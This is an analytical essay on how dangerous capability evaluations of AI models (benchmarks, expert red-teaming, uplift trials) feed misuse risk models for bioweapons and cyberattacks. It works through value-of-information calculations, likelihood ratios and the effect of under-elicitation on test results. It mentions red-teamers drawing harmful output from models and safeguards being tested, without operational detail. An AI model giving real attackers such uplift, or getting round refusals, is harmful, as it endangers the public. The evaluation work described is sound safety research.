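# The value of information from dangerous capability evaluations in misuse risk models

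## Misuse risk models and dangerous capability evaluations

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Developers of the most capable models run these tests before release, mainly for biological and chemical weapons and for cyberattacks. A set of exam-style questions costs little to run on a new model, while an experiment in which novices work with the AI system takes far more money and staff. A developer that already has results from the cheaper tests must decide whether the experiment is worth its cost. The experiment would measure much more precisely how far the model helps a novice, but nobody knows with any precision how many people would go on to attempt an attack, or how many would die if one of them succeeded.

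In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research non-profit GovAI, Righetti (2025) asks how much more likely a major epidemic would become if a study found that an AI system let 10% more science graduates make a known virus. The study's result alone is not enough to answer this. The developer is trying to judge what decision analysts call the value of information, which is the expected improvement in a decision's outcome from learning something before deciding. Estimating this requires a model that connects test results to harm.

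### The risk model

A misuse risk model breaks the expected harm from a kind of attack into factors and multiplies them. In its simplest form it has four:

Total risk = A × I × P × S

A is the number of people with the minimum skills and money to attempt the attack. I is intent, the rate at which those people attempt one in a year (Righetti calls it the radicalization rate). P is the chance that an attempt succeeds. S is severity, the harm a successful attempt causes. Total risk is then the expected harm per year from all attacks of that kind, with or without AI.

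Researchers divide the product into different factors. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, multiplies the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the same four factors to cyberattacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) combines the first two into a yearly number of attacks, calculates the product separately for each route to harm, and adds up the results. Righetti uses six factors. The models differ mostly because the modellers had different views about which quantities they could estimate.

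The chance of success is usually itself a product of probabilities, because an attack has several steps and fails if any required step fails. If there are five steps, and each succeeds half the time given that the earlier ones did, the whole attempt succeeds about 3% of the time. An AI system that raises every step to 60% increases the overall chance to almost 8%, but raising only one step to 60% increases it from 3.1% to just 3.8%. A test that covers a single step may therefore reveal little about P.

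The table below runs the four-factor model on invented round numbers. They illustrate the arithmetic and are nobody's estimate of anything.

| Factor | Without the AI system | With the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| People who could attempt (A) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Intent (I), attempts per person per year | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Chance of success (P) | 1% | 3% |
| Severity (S) | 100,000 deaths | 100,000 deaths |
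| Total risk | 1,000 deaths a year | 3,000 deaths a year |

With one attempt a year, a success comes about once a century in the first column and about once every 33 years in the second. A model's "deaths per year" is therefore an average over many years, and in almost all of them nobody dies.

### Total risk and AI-added risk

Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task when they have the AI system, compared with other available tools. In the table it is two percentage points. AI-added risk is total risk with the AI system available minus total risk without it, so here 2,000 deaths a year. If the system changes nothing except the chance of success, there is a shortcut:

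AI-added risk = A × I × uplift × S

Safeguards, such as refusing certain requests or restricting access, can only reduce the deaths that AI adds. The other 1,000 deaths a year in the example would remain however strict the developer became. The shortcut also shows that an uplift figure alone doesn't determine how many deaths AI adds. The same two points of uplift would add 200 deaths a year if intent were ten times lower and 20,000 if it were ten times higher.

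The shortcut can mislead because an AI system could change attack volume, success or harm per success. Anterola and colleagues therefore write the difference in full, with separate AI and no-AI values for each. In the example, the system might also double the number of attempts because people who would have given up beforehand now think they have a chance. Total risk would then reach 6,000 and AI-added risk 5,000, but the measured uplift would still be two points.

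The size of the uplift also depends on what "without it" means. Murray and colleagues set their baseline at attackers who use little or no AI. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes the more common notion among developers, marginal risk, which counts only what a model adds to what is already available. A new model that performs about as well as several freely downloadable ones could look dangerous on the first comparison and almost harmless on the second. The definition of uplift above uses the second.

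### What the evaluations measure

Zhang sorts misuse evaluations into three kinds. The first is automated tests. In biology, these are mostly benchmarks with a fixed set of questions, and a program scores the model's answers. One well-known example has 322 questions about practical laboratory know-how, written by virologists with doctorates. Cyber benchmarks more often give the model tasks to carry out. Benchmarks are repeatable and allow comparisons between models, but they leave out the back-and-forth between a person and a model that real misuse would involve. Their scores are also in benchmark-specific units. The framework *FUSE* (2026), for example, gives a composite harm score in rubric points per query, and its documentation states that this is not "a calibrated probability of real-world harm".

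In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and try to get dangerous help from the model. They can follow up on promising answers and judge whether impressive-looking advice would actually be useful. Zhang notes that the results depend heavily on who the testers are and what resources they have. Red teams also test safeguards once a developer has installed them. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, an account of Google DeepMind's practice, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) say that this testing can show how hard it is to access a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

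An uplift trial randomly gives some participants access to an AI system and compares their success with that of the others. Of the three methods, it comes closest to measuring a quantity in the risk model, because the difference between the groups is an uplift, at least for the task, participants and time limit that the researchers chose. Murray and colleagues consider trials and red-teaming the most comprehensive evidence available, but build their own risk models on benchmarks. Trials and red-teaming are expensive, and their results apply to one AI system and are soon outdated by the next.

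Uplift trials, benchmarks and red-teaming all inform the same factor, the chance of success. A trial estimates the change in that chance for some part of the task, while benchmarks and red-teaming give indirect evidence that someone has to translate into such an estimate. Uplift trials may help with two of Righetti's parameters, the success rates for laboratory work and for the operational side of an attack. He uses statistics on degrees and wealth for the number of capable people, and the literature on natural pandemics for the death toll. He notes that experts disagree about intent and that national security agencies may hold private data on it.

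AI might affect intent, for instance by bringing this kind of attack to the attention of people who had never considered it, but none of the three methods measures that. Righetti includes one capability that would change how likely a completed attack is to grow into an epidemic. A developer could test for that capability, so evaluations can provide a little information about what happens after an attack succeeds, but they don't estimate how many people the epidemic would kill.

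### If-then thresholds

In practice, developers mostly do not do the multiplication. Zhang found twelve developers with published frontier safety policies as of April 2026. Such policies became standard after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. He describes them as nested if-then commitments, in which the developer applies safeguards it chose in advance if a model's evaluated capabilities cross a defined threshold. Crossing a lower threshold might limit access to verified users, and crossing a higher one might rule out public release. Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model publicly because of the model's cyber capabilities.

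In Shah and colleagues' account, the developer works out what capability an attacker would need, sets a threshold there, and ties it to a score on a set of test tasks. If the model scores below that, the developer argues that severe misuse is implausible and that no mitigation is needed. This argument does not require an estimate of how many attackers exist.

Some thresholds are indeed worded in terms of risk. Anterola and colleagues compared the companies' wording for cyber misuse and found that Google DeepMind's threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", while OpenAI's describe what the model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's "High" threshold but not DeepMind's. To estimate yearly harm from either wording, Anterola and colleagues had to supply their own attack volumes and success rates,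 which they label as illustrative. They produced estimates for cyber misuse but judged the evidence for biology too thin to support any numerical threshold.

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI object that the policies set thresholds for capabilities but not for risks, and that analyzing capabilities alone leaves out how attackers behave, whom they target and how harm comes about. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), also from SaferAI, argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that developers have been treating capability scores as the output of a risk model when they are an input. Murray and colleagues want a rule for AI closer to the one in American aviation, where failures that would prevent continued safe flight must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A regulator can compare a number like that with a stated tolerance.

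*What Makes an Evaluation Useful* (2025) instead recommends relying mainly on capability thresholds, and accepts risk thresholds only where they lead to clear capability thresholds. It argues that disagreement while experts are designing a test does limited damage, but that disagreement over whether a finished model has crossed a threshold is much worse. This seems right as far as it goes, since in the toy calculation two auditors could repeat the test that found a rise from 1% to 3%, but neither could check the figure for intent.

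A capability threshold still depends on the unknown factors. A developer that adds safeguards at two points of uplift and not at one has in effect judged that A × I × S is large enough to justify them in the first case but not the second. Because the developer has not written this judgement down, nobody can say what evidence would change it.

### Intervals, orders of magnitude and log variance

Because the factors are so uncertain, modellers report ranges. A 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of an estimate, so the modeller thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the interval and a 5% chance that it is above. For example, Anterola and colleagues take their baseline for worldwide cybercrime from an early 2026 estimate of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That interval spans one order of magnitude, or a factor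 of ten.

Log variance, the variance of a quantity's base-10 logarithm, is a convenient measure of spread for a product of uncertain factors. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and if the factors are independent, the variances of their logarithms add up. If a quantity's logarithm is normally distributed, its 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide. A 90% interval of one order of magnitude then corresponds to a log variance of (1/3.29)², or about 0.09. Doubling the width to two orders of magnitude quadruples the log variance, to about 0.37.

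Here is the earlier example again, now with the AI system available and invented ranges instead of single numbers. Only the number of capable people stays fixed, at one million.

| Factor | 90% interval | Orders of magnitude | Log variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent, per person per year | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 0.37 |
| Chance of success | 1% to 10% | 1 | 0.09 |
| Severity | 10,000 to 1,000,000 deaths | 2 | 0.37 |
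| Total risk | 100 to 100,000 deaths a year | 3 | 0.83 |

The squares of the widths add (4 + 1 + 4 = 9), so the combined width is the square root of nine, or three orders of magnitude, rather than the five that adding the widths would give. The chance of success, the only factor in the table that evaluations inform, accounts for one ninth of the log variance.

The middle of such an interval is also a poor estimate of total risk, which is defined as the mean, or expected, harm. The median here is about 3,200 deaths a year, but the high values raise the mean to about 29,000.

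Adding log variances requires the factors to be independent, and they may not be. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores any link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although one might expect more people to try when success is more likely. If the two rise together, the true interval for total risk is wider than the one calculated by adding the variances.

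Uncertainty about severity comes partly from not knowing how bad such attacks would be on average, and partly from chance, since two equally competent attacks could end very differently. Research can reduce only the first kind. Murray and colleagues ask their experts only about the average, and warn that this probably understates total risk where a few extreme events cause most of the harm. Other severity intervals may mix the two kinds of uncertainty, in which case their log variance overstates how much there is to learn.

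## How the value of information is defined and calculated

The value of information measures only how much the information improves a decision, such as whether to add a safeguard. A developer whose estimate of total risk spans three orders of magnitude may not need a narrower one, because the estimate can become much more precise without changing the decision.

### Perfect and imperfect information

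Suppose a developer thinks there is a 0.3 probability that its new model gives serious uplift. A safeguard would prevent a harm of 100 if the uplift is serious and no harm otherwise. Its downsides, including engineering time and the annoyance of legitimate users whose questions the model refuses, total 20. The numbers are invented, and putting them all in one unit hides a difficult judgement about how much burden is worth accepting to save a life.

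With no further information, adding the safeguard is worth 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10 more than leaving it out, so the developer adds it. In the 70% of cases where the safeguard brings no benefit, the developer loses the 20.

If the developer could find out for certain whether the uplift is serious, it would add the safeguard only in the serious cases and gain 80 each time, or 0.3 × 80 = 24 on average. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the increase from 10 to 24, which is 14. No study can do better than certainty, so 14 is the most that any research on this question could be worth to the developer.

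Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose a test is positive in 80% of the cases where the uplift is serious and in 20% of the cases where it isn't. The chance of a positive result is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. A positive result raises the probability of serious uplift to 0.24/0.38 ≈ 0.63, and a negative one lowers it to 0.06/0.62 ≈ 0.10. The safeguard is worth adding when the probability is above 20/100 = 0.2, so the developer adds it after a positive result and leaves it out after a negative one. On average this is worth 0.24 × 100 − 0.38 × 20 = 16.4, which is 6.4 more than acting without the test, and this difference is the expected value of sample information (EVSI).

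Both quantities go back to Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), a work on business decisions, and Ronald Howard developed the idea further in his 1966 article *Information Value Theory*. Let θ be everything the decision-maker is uncertain about, and let u(d, θ) be how well choice d turns out. The value of the best choice on present information is then V = max_d E[u(d, θ)], where E is an average over whatever remains uncertain and max_d is the highest value among the available choices.

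V = max_d E[u(d, θ)]

EVPI = E[max_d u(d, θ)] − V

EVPPI(φ) = E[max_d E[u(d, θ) | φ]] − V

EVSI(y) = E[max_d E[u(d, θ) | y]] − V

The EVPI measures the decision-maker's expected benefit from learning all of θ before choosing. The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) measures the expected benefit from learning one quantity φ exactly while the others stay uncertain. The EVSI measures the expected benefit from seeing y, the result of a particular study.

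### Learning one quantity at a time

The EVPPI only differs from the EVPI when there are several uncertain quantities. In the example, the harm of 100 could be an average that depends on severity and on how well the safeguard works. Suppose severity is 0.8 times its average with probability 0.9 and 2.8 times its average with probability 0.1, and the safeguard prevents either half or one and a half times as much harm as the developer expects, with equal probability. If all three quantities are independent, the average is still 100 and adding the safeguard is still worth 10.

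| Quantity the developer learns | Expected harm prevented, once it knows | EVPPI |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the uplift is serious | 100 (probability 0.3) or 0 (0.7) | 14 |
| Severity | 24 (0.9) or 84 (0.1) | 0 |
| How well the safeguard works | 15 (0.5) or 45 (0.5) | 2.5 |

Learning the severity is worth nothing here, because the safeguard prevents more than 20 of expected harm in either case. But if the developer learned how well the safeguard works, half the time it would find that the safeguard costs 20 and prevents only 15 of expected harm, so this information has some value.

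These values cannot simply be added. Learning severity alone is worth nothing, but learning both severity and the safeguard's performance is worth 3.6, because a developer with a weak safeguard would still want it if attacks were much worse than expected. Learning all three quantities is worth 14, the same as learning about uplift alone. Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, note that a group of quantities can be worth more or less than the sum of its members.

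They also warn that the EVPI can overstate the most that research could be worth. In their example, engineers choose between three protection systems without knowing how large a load the system will have to withstand. Perfect information is worth €2.3 million if it includes the load that will actually occur. But no research can reveal that load in advance, because it is partly a matter of chance. Perfect knowledge of everything else, including the distribution that the load comes from, is worth only €0.92 million. In a misuse model, the corresponding mistake would be to count the value of knowing whether someone will attack next year, when research could at best establish how often such attacks happen on average.

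### The net value of a study

A study is worth running if its EVSI exceeds its cost. *Invasive urodynamic testing prior to surgical treatment for stress urinary incontinence*, a health-economic analysis of whether to test bladder function before an operation, includes in that cost both the money spent on the research and the opportunity lost while doctors wait for its recommendations.

Net value = EVSI − cost of the study − cost of delay

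The same calculation can determine a study's sample size, since the best size is the one with the highest net value. In the safeguard example, if the test costs 2 and the resulting delay costs 3, the net value of testing is 1.4. If the delay costs 5 instead, the net value is −0.6, and the developer should add the safeguard without testing.

The downside of a delay depends on what the developer does while it waits. If it holds the model back, users lose the benefits of having it. If it releases the model without the safeguard, the downside is any harm that occurs in the meantime. It could also release the model with the safeguard on and test afterwards, in which case the only downside is the burden of a safeguard that may turn out to be unnecessary.

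### Information that cannot change the choice

Information has value only if some possible result would change the developer's choice, so a test can shift the developer's beliefs a great deal and still have an EVSI of zero. The table below uses the original example and the same 80/20 test but varies the cost of the safeguard.

| Cost of the safeguard | Best choice without the test | EVPI | EVSI |
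|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Add it | 3.5 | 0 |
| 10 | Add it | 7 | 0.2 |
| 20 | Add it | 14 | 6.4 |
| 30 | Either | 21 | 12.6 |
| 50 | Leave it out | 15 | 5 |
| 70 | Leave it out | 9 | 0 |

The cheaper the safeguard, the lower the probability of serious uplift at which it is worth adding. Below a cost of about 9.7, the probability stays above that threshold even after a negative result, so the developer adds the safeguard whatever the test shows. Perfect information still has value at a cost of 5, because a developer certain that there was no serious uplift would save the 5. At a cost of 70, even a positive result does not justify the safeguard. The test is worth most at a cost of 30, where the developer would otherwise have no preference between adding the safeguard and leaving it out.

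Safety engineers face a similar decision. *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* (Straub, Ehre and Papaioannou, 2021) gives the example of a structure whose failure would cost 100 times as much as replacing it, so replacement makes sense if the probability of failure is above 1%. The estimated probability is 0.74%, so the owner does not replace it. Measuring one of the structure's properties then has value only to the extent that the result might raise the estimate above 1%. A measurement that could only move the estimate to 0.9% or 0.1% has no value, because the owner would keep the structure either way.

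Felli and Hazen (1999), in *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis*, express the EVPPI as the probability that the information changes the choice times the average gain when it does. In the safeguard example, the EVPI of 14 is the 0.7 probability of dropping the safeguard times the 20 this saves. The value of the test is a 0.62 probability of changing the choice times an average gain of about 10.3. The gain is smaller because some of the models that test negative do give serious uplift. Before paying for a test, a developer can make a rough check of whether it could change the choice by writing down what it would do after each possible result.

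### Why free information cannot hurt an ideal decision-maker

None of the values in the table is negative. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this holds for any decision, as long as the information is free. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why people should prefer to act on a probability based on more evidence if a probability based on less evidence is equally correct relative to that evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces similar arguments to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and a 1954 book by Leonard Savage.

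The proof is short. It divides the expected value of each choice into the parts that come from each possible test result. With the safeguard at its original cost of 20, the parts are:

| | Positive result | Negative result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the safeguard | 16.4 | −6.4 | 10 |
| Leave it out | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The developer must choose a single row without the test, and the best row gives 10, but with the test it can pick the better entry in each column, which gives 16.4. Choosing column by column can never do worse than choosing a single row, because the developer can still pick the same row in every column. It does better unless one row is best in every column.

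Good assumed a decision-maker of the kind Savage described, who has a probability for every hypothesis and maximises expected utility. The decision-maker must also learn something for certain and update on it by Bayes' rule, though Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended Good's theorem to uncertain evidence. Making the observation must not affect any event that the outcome of the choice depends on, and the decision-maker must expect to choose well afterwards. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim and looks for the fault in its assumptions.

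AI developers may well fail to meet the last condition. Suppose the safeguard costs only 5, but the developer has a rule of adding safeguards only if the test is positive. Without the test, it would have added the safeguard and gained 25 on average. With the test and the rule, it gains 0.24 × 100 − 0.38 × 5 = 22.1 on average. The developer is 2.9 worse off even though the test is free, because the rule makes it leave out the safeguard after a negative test, when there is still a 10% chance of serious uplift. The frontier safety policies that Zhang describes carry this risk if their thresholds do not reflect what the safeguards cost.

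The theorem also covers only a single decision-maker. A developer might expect a court to treat it more harshly for a risk it had measured than for one it had never investigated. Measuring the risk then has a downside for the developer, even if everyone else would benefit from it. Publishing a result can also affect what attackers do.

### When one test is better than another

At a given safeguard cost, a developer can rank any two tests by their EVSI. A test must meet a much stricter condition to be better for every possible decision. David Blackwell showed in 1951 that one test is at least as useful as another to every decision-maker, whatever the payoffs, if and only if someone could reproduce the second test's results by adding random noise to the results of the first.

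For example, if a clerk reversed a quarter of the 80/20 test's results at random, the reported result would be positive in 65% of serious cases and 35% of the others. No developer could prefer this version to the original. At a safeguard cost of 20, its EVSI is 0.7 instead of 6.4.

Most pairs of tests are not related in this way. For example, a strict test might be positive in half of the serious cases and none of the others, while a sensitive test might be positive in all of the serious cases and half of the others. The prior probability is still 0.3.

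| Cost of the safeguard | EVSI of the strict test | EVSI of the sensitive test |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 7 |
| 50 | 7.5 | 0 |

When the safeguard is cheap, the developer will add it unless it gets an all-clear it can trust, which only the sensitive test can give. When the safeguard is expensive, the developer needs an alarm it can trust before adding it. A benchmark can therefore be more useful than an uplift trial for some decisions, even though the trial is more realistic, because a small trial could miss a serious effect that the benchmark would have flagged. Running both is at least as informative as running either alone, but the developer has to pay for both.

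### Decision value and variance

Sensitivity analysis identifies which uncertain inputs matter most to a model's output. The usual approach ranks inputs by how much of the output's variance they account for, much as the log variances did in the four-factor model. *Decision-theoretic sensitivity analysis for complex computer models* (Oakley, 2009) argues that much of this literature ignores the decision, and that uncertainty measured by variance may differ from uncertainty about which choice is best. *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information* (Felli and Hazen, 1998) had already proposed ranking inputs by their value of perfect information instead.

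In the example with three uncertain quantities, ranking by variance gives a different order from ranking by EVPPI. Learning the severity would reduce the variance of the harm prevented by 324 on average, and learning how well the safeguard works would reduce it by 225. But severity has an EVPPI of zero, while the safeguard's performance has an EVPPI of 2.5. Most of severity's contribution to the variance comes from the one-in-ten chance that attacks are much worse than expected, and in that case the developer does what it was going to do anyway. This might change if the developer also had a stronger and more expensive safeguard available, because learning that attacks are much worse than expected could then be a reason to use it. The EVPPI always depends on which options the analyst has included.

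The engineers are choosing between three protection systems that cost €13, €15 and €17 million, with expected losses of €5.31, €0.84 and €0.12 million respectively. The middle system has the lowest total, so they would choose it without further information. Straub and colleagues find that learning the strength of the cheapest system is worth €459,000, while learning the strength of the middle one is worth only €81,000. If the cheapest turned out to be stronger than expected, the engineers could switch to it and save up to €2 million in construction costs. The cheapest system's strength would have no weight in an analysis of the variance of losses under the middle system, because those losses do not depend on it.

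In medical decisions, EVPPI can also differ from other conventional measures of sensitivity. In their 1999 paper, Felli and Hazen reanalysed a published comparison of treatments for a throat cancer, in which surgery followed by radiation came out best, at 108 quality-adjusted weeks of survival. The original analysts had varied inputs to see how close each was to the value at which another treatment would be better, and judged the choice at least somewhat sensitive to five of them. None of the five had an EVPPI above 1.2% of the 108 weeks. The input with the highest EVPPI was the chance of disease-free survival after radiation, which the original analysts had not flagged. Felli and Hazen had to assign many of the probability distributions themselves, so the percentages are rough.

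Variance is the right measure when the decision is to report an estimate. Suppose an analyst must announce a number for total risk and the loss is the square of the error. The best number to announce is the mean, and the expected loss is then the variance. Straub and colleagues (2021) show that the EVPPI of an input under this loss equals the average amount by which learning it would reduce the variance. Variance and EVPPI can also agree when a decision-maker can adjust something continuously. When the engineers could choose any level of strength instead of one of three systems, both measures ranked the uncertain inputs in the same order. A developer that could make its refusals slightly stricter or looser could use more kinds of information than one that can only switch a safeguard on or off.

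### Computing the EVPPI from Monte Carlo samples

When more than a few quantities are uncertain, analysts usually use Monte Carlo simulation instead of tables like the ones above. They draw thousands of sets of values from the distributions of the uncertain quantities and run the model on each set. The option with the highest average net benefit across the runs is the best choice on present information. The average of the highest net benefit in each run is the expected net benefit of deciding with perfect information.

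The EVPPI is harder to calculate because the decision-maker learns one factor but must still average over the rest. The direct method uses two nested loops. The outer loop draws a value for the factor of interest, and for each value the inner loop draws many sets of the remaining factors to find which option is best on average. *Estimating Multiparameter Partial Expected Value of Perfect Information* (Strong, Oakley and Brennan, 2013) describes a typical case with 1,000 draws in each loop, which requires a million runs of a model that may simulate 10,000 patients per run. The estimate is also biased upwards, because when the inner averages are noisy, the option with the highest average is often the one that happened to get favourable draws.

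Strong and colleagues' method needs only the runs that the analyst already has:

1. For each option, take the net benefit from every run and fit a flexible regression curve of net benefit against the factor of interest.
2. Read the fitted value for each option at each run's value of that factor. This estimates the option's average net benefit if the decision-maker knew the factor and nothing else.
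3. In each run, take the highest of the fitted values, and average these over all the runs.
4. Subtract the average fitted value of the option that is best on present information.

The regression replaces the inner loop because it averages out variation from the other factors. With two options, the analyst needs only one regression, on the difference in net benefit between them. Straub and colleagues prefer to use the fitted curves only to pick an option in each run, then average the net benefits that the model actually produced for the chosen options. Errors in the curves then affect the estimate only where they lead to a wrong choice.

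The regression is unnecessary for the simplest misuse models. Strong and colleagues point out that if a model only multiplies and adds independent inputs, the analyst can calculate the inner average exactly. In the four-factor model, the expected total risk for a known chance of success is that chance multiplied by the means of the other three factors. Regression becomes useful when the factors depend on each other, for example when more people attempt attacks because success is more likely. Regression should work less well when a few runs with extreme death tolls dominate the averages, because the curve depends heavily on where those runs fall. A misuse model with wide intervals will probably need many more runs than a typical medical one.

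Strong, Oakley and colleagues, in *Estimating the Expected Value of Sample Information*, extend the regression method to calculate the EVSI of a proposed study. For each run, the analyst simulates the study's result as if that run's values were true. The analyst then regresses net benefit on the simulated results. To simulate them, the analyst must judge how probable each result would be at each level of uplift.

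## How an evaluation result should change a probability

The 80/20 test in the safeguard example had known error rates. A real evaluation gives the developer only a score. To interpret it, the developer has to estimate how probable that score would be with and without serious uplift.

### The likelihood ratio of an evaluation

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.3 corresponds to odds of 0.3/0.7, or 3 to 7.

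Odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

Likelihood ratio = P(result | serious uplift) / P(result | no serious uplift)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the uplift is serious divided by its probability if it isn't. For the 80/20 test, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 80/20 = 4, which turns odds of 3 to 7 into 12 to 7, or a probability of 0.63, as before. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 20/80 = 0.25, which lowers the odds to 3 to 28, or a probability of 0.10. A result with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the probability unchanged.

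Both probabilities in the ratio concern uplift to real attackers, with the skills and equipment they would have. A developer can more easily measure how often a model with good knowledge of virology scores above a benchmark's threshold, but that frequency helps to estimate the two probabilities only if the developer also knows how often such knowledge would give an attacker uplift. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) criticises benchmark scores that depend on chains of proxies like this one, where the designers assume that the links are valid instead of justifying them.

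The denominator of the likelihood ratio is easy to forget. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of a red-teaming procedure that gets harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones. Despite the 90% success rate on unsafe models, a success has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06. The example concerns harmful output, but the same arithmetic applies to uplift.

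How strong the evidence has to be depends on the decision. In the safeguard example, the developer leaves the safeguard out if the probability is below 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. The starting odds are 3 to 7, so a negative result changes the choice only if its likelihood ratio is below 0.58. If the safeguard prevented a harm of 1,000 instead of 100 at the same cost, the developer would leave it out only below a probability of 0.02, which would require a likelihood ratio below about 0.05. A test with a 20% false-positive rate would then need to catch more than 96% of the dangerous models. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, a post from a biosecurity non-profit, stresses that wrongly clearing a model does far more harm than a false alarm. That is a reason to require a stronger negative result before dropping a safeguard, but it doesn't change how strong any particular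 result is.

### Estimating the two probabilities

Nobody observes either probability directly, because that would take a group of models known to give real attackers serious uplift and another group known not to. SecureBio points out that even after an attack, investigators would struggle to establish whether it would have happened without AI.

Uplift trials are the closest substitute. SecureBio proposes using them to find "correlates of uplift", much as vaccine researchers use easily measured immune markers to estimate how well a vaccine protects people. Researchers would run a trial, record where the AI system helped participants and where it failed to, and check whether benchmark scores reflect the same strengths and failures. If they do, the benchmark could estimate the uplift from later models without a new trial each time. SecureBio estimates that a well-powered trial costs millions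 of dollars, while developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands.

Kaur recommends measuring a test's sensitivity, the share of dangerous models it catches, on a positive control (a reference model known to have the capability). Kaur says developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect them. The false-positive rate is harder to estimate because it requires models known to be acceptable, but a rough upper limit is sometimes enough. If the developer knew only that the 80/20 test's false-positive rate was between 0 and 50%, a negative result would still lower the probability from 0.30 to between 0.08 and 0.15. A positive result could raise it to anything from 0.41 to 1.

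Validating a test also requires many models. If trials had shown that ten models gave serious uplift, and eight of them tested positive, the 90% confidence interval for the test's sensitivity would still run from about 49% to 96%. SecureBio considers only one laboratory trial so far large enough to be convincing. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that trial, and found no sign that the models' strong scores on knowledge tests carried over fully to laboratory work.

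The alternative is to ask experts, as the Forecasting Research Institute did around the same trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe how 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong track records first predicted the results. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks with only the internet and 27% with AI as well. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The respondents also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered this estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, they gave a median of 0.7%.

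These answers combine at least two judgements: what the trial shows about uplift to real attackers, and how much that uplift would raise the risk of an outbreak. The outbreaks also include those caused by laboratory accidents, and helping novices might have little effect on those. A small change in the forecast could therefore mean that respondents thought the trial uninformative or that they thought uplift mattered little to this risk, so the change does not give a likelihood ratio for uplift.

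Experts' answers may also depend heavily on what they are asked to imagine. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert's estimate of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths rose by a factor of five, from 0.3% to 1.5%, given several hypothetical AI capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The fivefold increase in laboratory success that Parry and colleagues described only about doubled the estimated risk. The comparison is loose because the surveys asked different people about somewhat different events. Still, it would be surprising if real success in a laboratory were weaker evidence than a good score on a written test.

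### Under-elicitation and negative results

Under-elicitation is testing that fails to draw out an AI system's full ability, so the score understates what the system can do. Scores can rise substantially if testers give the model tools such as web search, train it further on the subject, or put more useful information in the prompt. SecureBio therefore treats scores as lower bounds in most cases, and thinks a motivated user with enough time could probably get more out of a model than a standard test does.

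The table shows what happens if under-elicitation cuts the sensitivity of the 80/20 test in half.

| | Full elicitation | Under-elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a positive result if the uplift is serious | 80% | 40% |
| Chance of a positive result if it isn't | 20% | 20% |
| Likelihood ratio of a negative result | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Probability of serious uplift after a negative result | 0.10 | 0.24 |
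| Probability of serious uplift after a positive result | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| EVSI | 6.4 | 0 |

With poor elicitation, a negative result lowers the probability only from 0.30 to 0.24, which is above the threshold of 0.20. The developer would therefore add the safeguard whatever the result, so the test has no value to it. Poor elicitation would probably also reduce false positives, but even if it eliminated them, a negative result would leave the probability just above 0.20. If the false-positive rate stays at 20%, the test needs a sensitivity of at least 53% before a negative result can justify leaving the safeguard out. The hypothetical validation study with ten models could not establish that the test's sensitivity is that high.

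A developer that doesn't know about the problem is worse off than one that never tests. After a negative result, it would put the probability at 0.10 and leave out the safeguard, when the true probability is 0.24. On average it would gain 0.12 × 100 − 0.26 × 20 = 6.8, compared with 10 for adding the safeguard without testing. Good's theorem that free information cannot hurt does not apply here, because it assumes that the decision-maker has the right likelihoods.

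More often the developer will be unsure how good its elicitation was. If it thinks sensitivities of 40% and 80% are equally likely, it should use the average, 60%. A negative result then lowers the probability to 0.18, and the test has an EVSI of 1.6. Evidence about the elicitation, such as the detection rate on a positive control, can therefore be valuable even though it isn't evidence about the new model.

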